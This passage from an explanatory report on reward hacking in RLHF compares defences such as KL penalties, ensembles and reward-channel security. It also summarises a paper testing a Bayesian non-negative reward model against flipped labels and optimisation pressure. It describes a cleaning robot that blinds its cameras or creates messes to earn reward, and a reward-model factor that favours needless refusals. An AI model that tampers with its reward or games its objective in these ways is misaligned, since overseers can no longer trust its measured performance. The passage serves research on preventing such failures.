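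| Estimating error rates from trusted labels | Yes | If the trusted labels cover similar cases | Yes, if the experts don't share it | No | No |
| KL penalty or early stopping | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Often, but not if errors have heavy tails | Only if tampering needs a large change in the policy |
| Pessimistic ensemble | Partly | Partly | No | Where the models disagree | No |
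| Expert checks on the policy's new responses | Yes, at a high cost | If the checks find them | Yes, if the experts don't share it | If the checks find them | Only if the policy can't influence the checks |
| Securing the reward channel | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three defences work on the labels, so they can't prevent errors that arise later. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a well-known example of a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess. The robot could tamper with its inputs by closing its cameras, and even perfect labels on pictures of clean and dirty rooms would not prevent this. It could also make messes to clean them up, which involves no tampering, and a better-chosen reward could discourage it.

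The same paper describes variations on two of the defences. Developers can average the parameters of several reward models to smooth out their individual errors, instead of running them as an ensemble. They can also penalise changes in the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes there, instead of using a KL penalty on its responses. Averaging still requires that the models do not share the error, and the penalty still requires that the original behaviour was acceptable.

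Combining methods can cover more of the table than any single method. For example, developers might correct randomly flipped labels, use trusted labels to look for shared bias, and check new responses as the policy changes. But these defences interact, as in the example with β, so results from testing each one separately may not hold for the combination.

### A reward model tested against flips and optimisation

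Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, tested one design against both problems. An ordinary reward model turns each response into a list of numbers and adds them up, with a positive or negative weight for each. The Bayesian non-negative reward model, BNRM, instead calculates

r̂ = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K.

Each θ measures how strongly a factor is present in the response, and each Φ is that factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. Neither can be negative. The paper's design uses 1,024 factors.

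The model treats the factors and weights as uncertain. For each one, it learns the shape and scale of a Weibull distribution, which is a distribution over positive numbers, and draws a value from it during training. A small penalty is added to the Bradley–Terry loss when these distributions move away from a fixed starting assumption, or prior. The aim is for each response to activate only a few factors, and for features that predict preferences unreliably to receive weights near zero. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the method increased training time by only 1.3%.

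The researchers trained reward models with about 2 billion parameters on 40,000 comparisons. With the original labels, an ordinary reward model based on Gemma 2B predicted 68.8% of held-out preferences and BNRM predicted 74.2%. With 25% of the training labels flipped, the figures were 66.0% and 71.8%. BNRM's lead was 5.8 points with the flipped labels and 5.4 points without them, so most of the improvement seems to come from a better reward model in general, not from special tolerance of flips. GRM, an earlier method that also trains the reward model to generate text, reached 71.1% with the flipped labels.

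Duan and colleagues tested optimisation using best-of-N, with N up to 405, and a separate gold reward model. With the newer Gemma 2 model, the ordinary reward model gave its chosen responses the highest scores of the three compared, but the gold model rated those responses lowest and BNRM's choices highest.

They also trained a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters against a larger BNRM. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers in 50% of comparisons and the starting policy's in 22%, with ties in the rest. Two human experts who judged 50 pairs preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the starting policy 31%. These results show that training improved the policy, but not that BNRM prevented reward hacking, because the trained policy was compared with the starting policy instead of one trained with an ordinary reward model.

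The paper does not report adding flipped labels in either optimisation test, so it does not test whether BNRM resists optimisation after learning from noisy labels. It does provide separate evidence that BNRM copes with noisy labels and that it resists moderate optimisation.

BNRM also reduced the common bias toward longer responses without any labels that identified it. On a set of difficult pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But accuracy on such pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so the reward model relied less on length but still scored the worse response higher most of the time.

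The separate factors make some remaining errors easier to find. One of the 20 factors with the largest weights responded strongly to the answer "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", given to a user who asked how to blow up a balloon. GPT-5, which the researchers used to interpret the factors, described this one as a mixture of needless refusals, harmful instructions and other poor answers. Because no weight can be negative, the factor can only raise a response's score.
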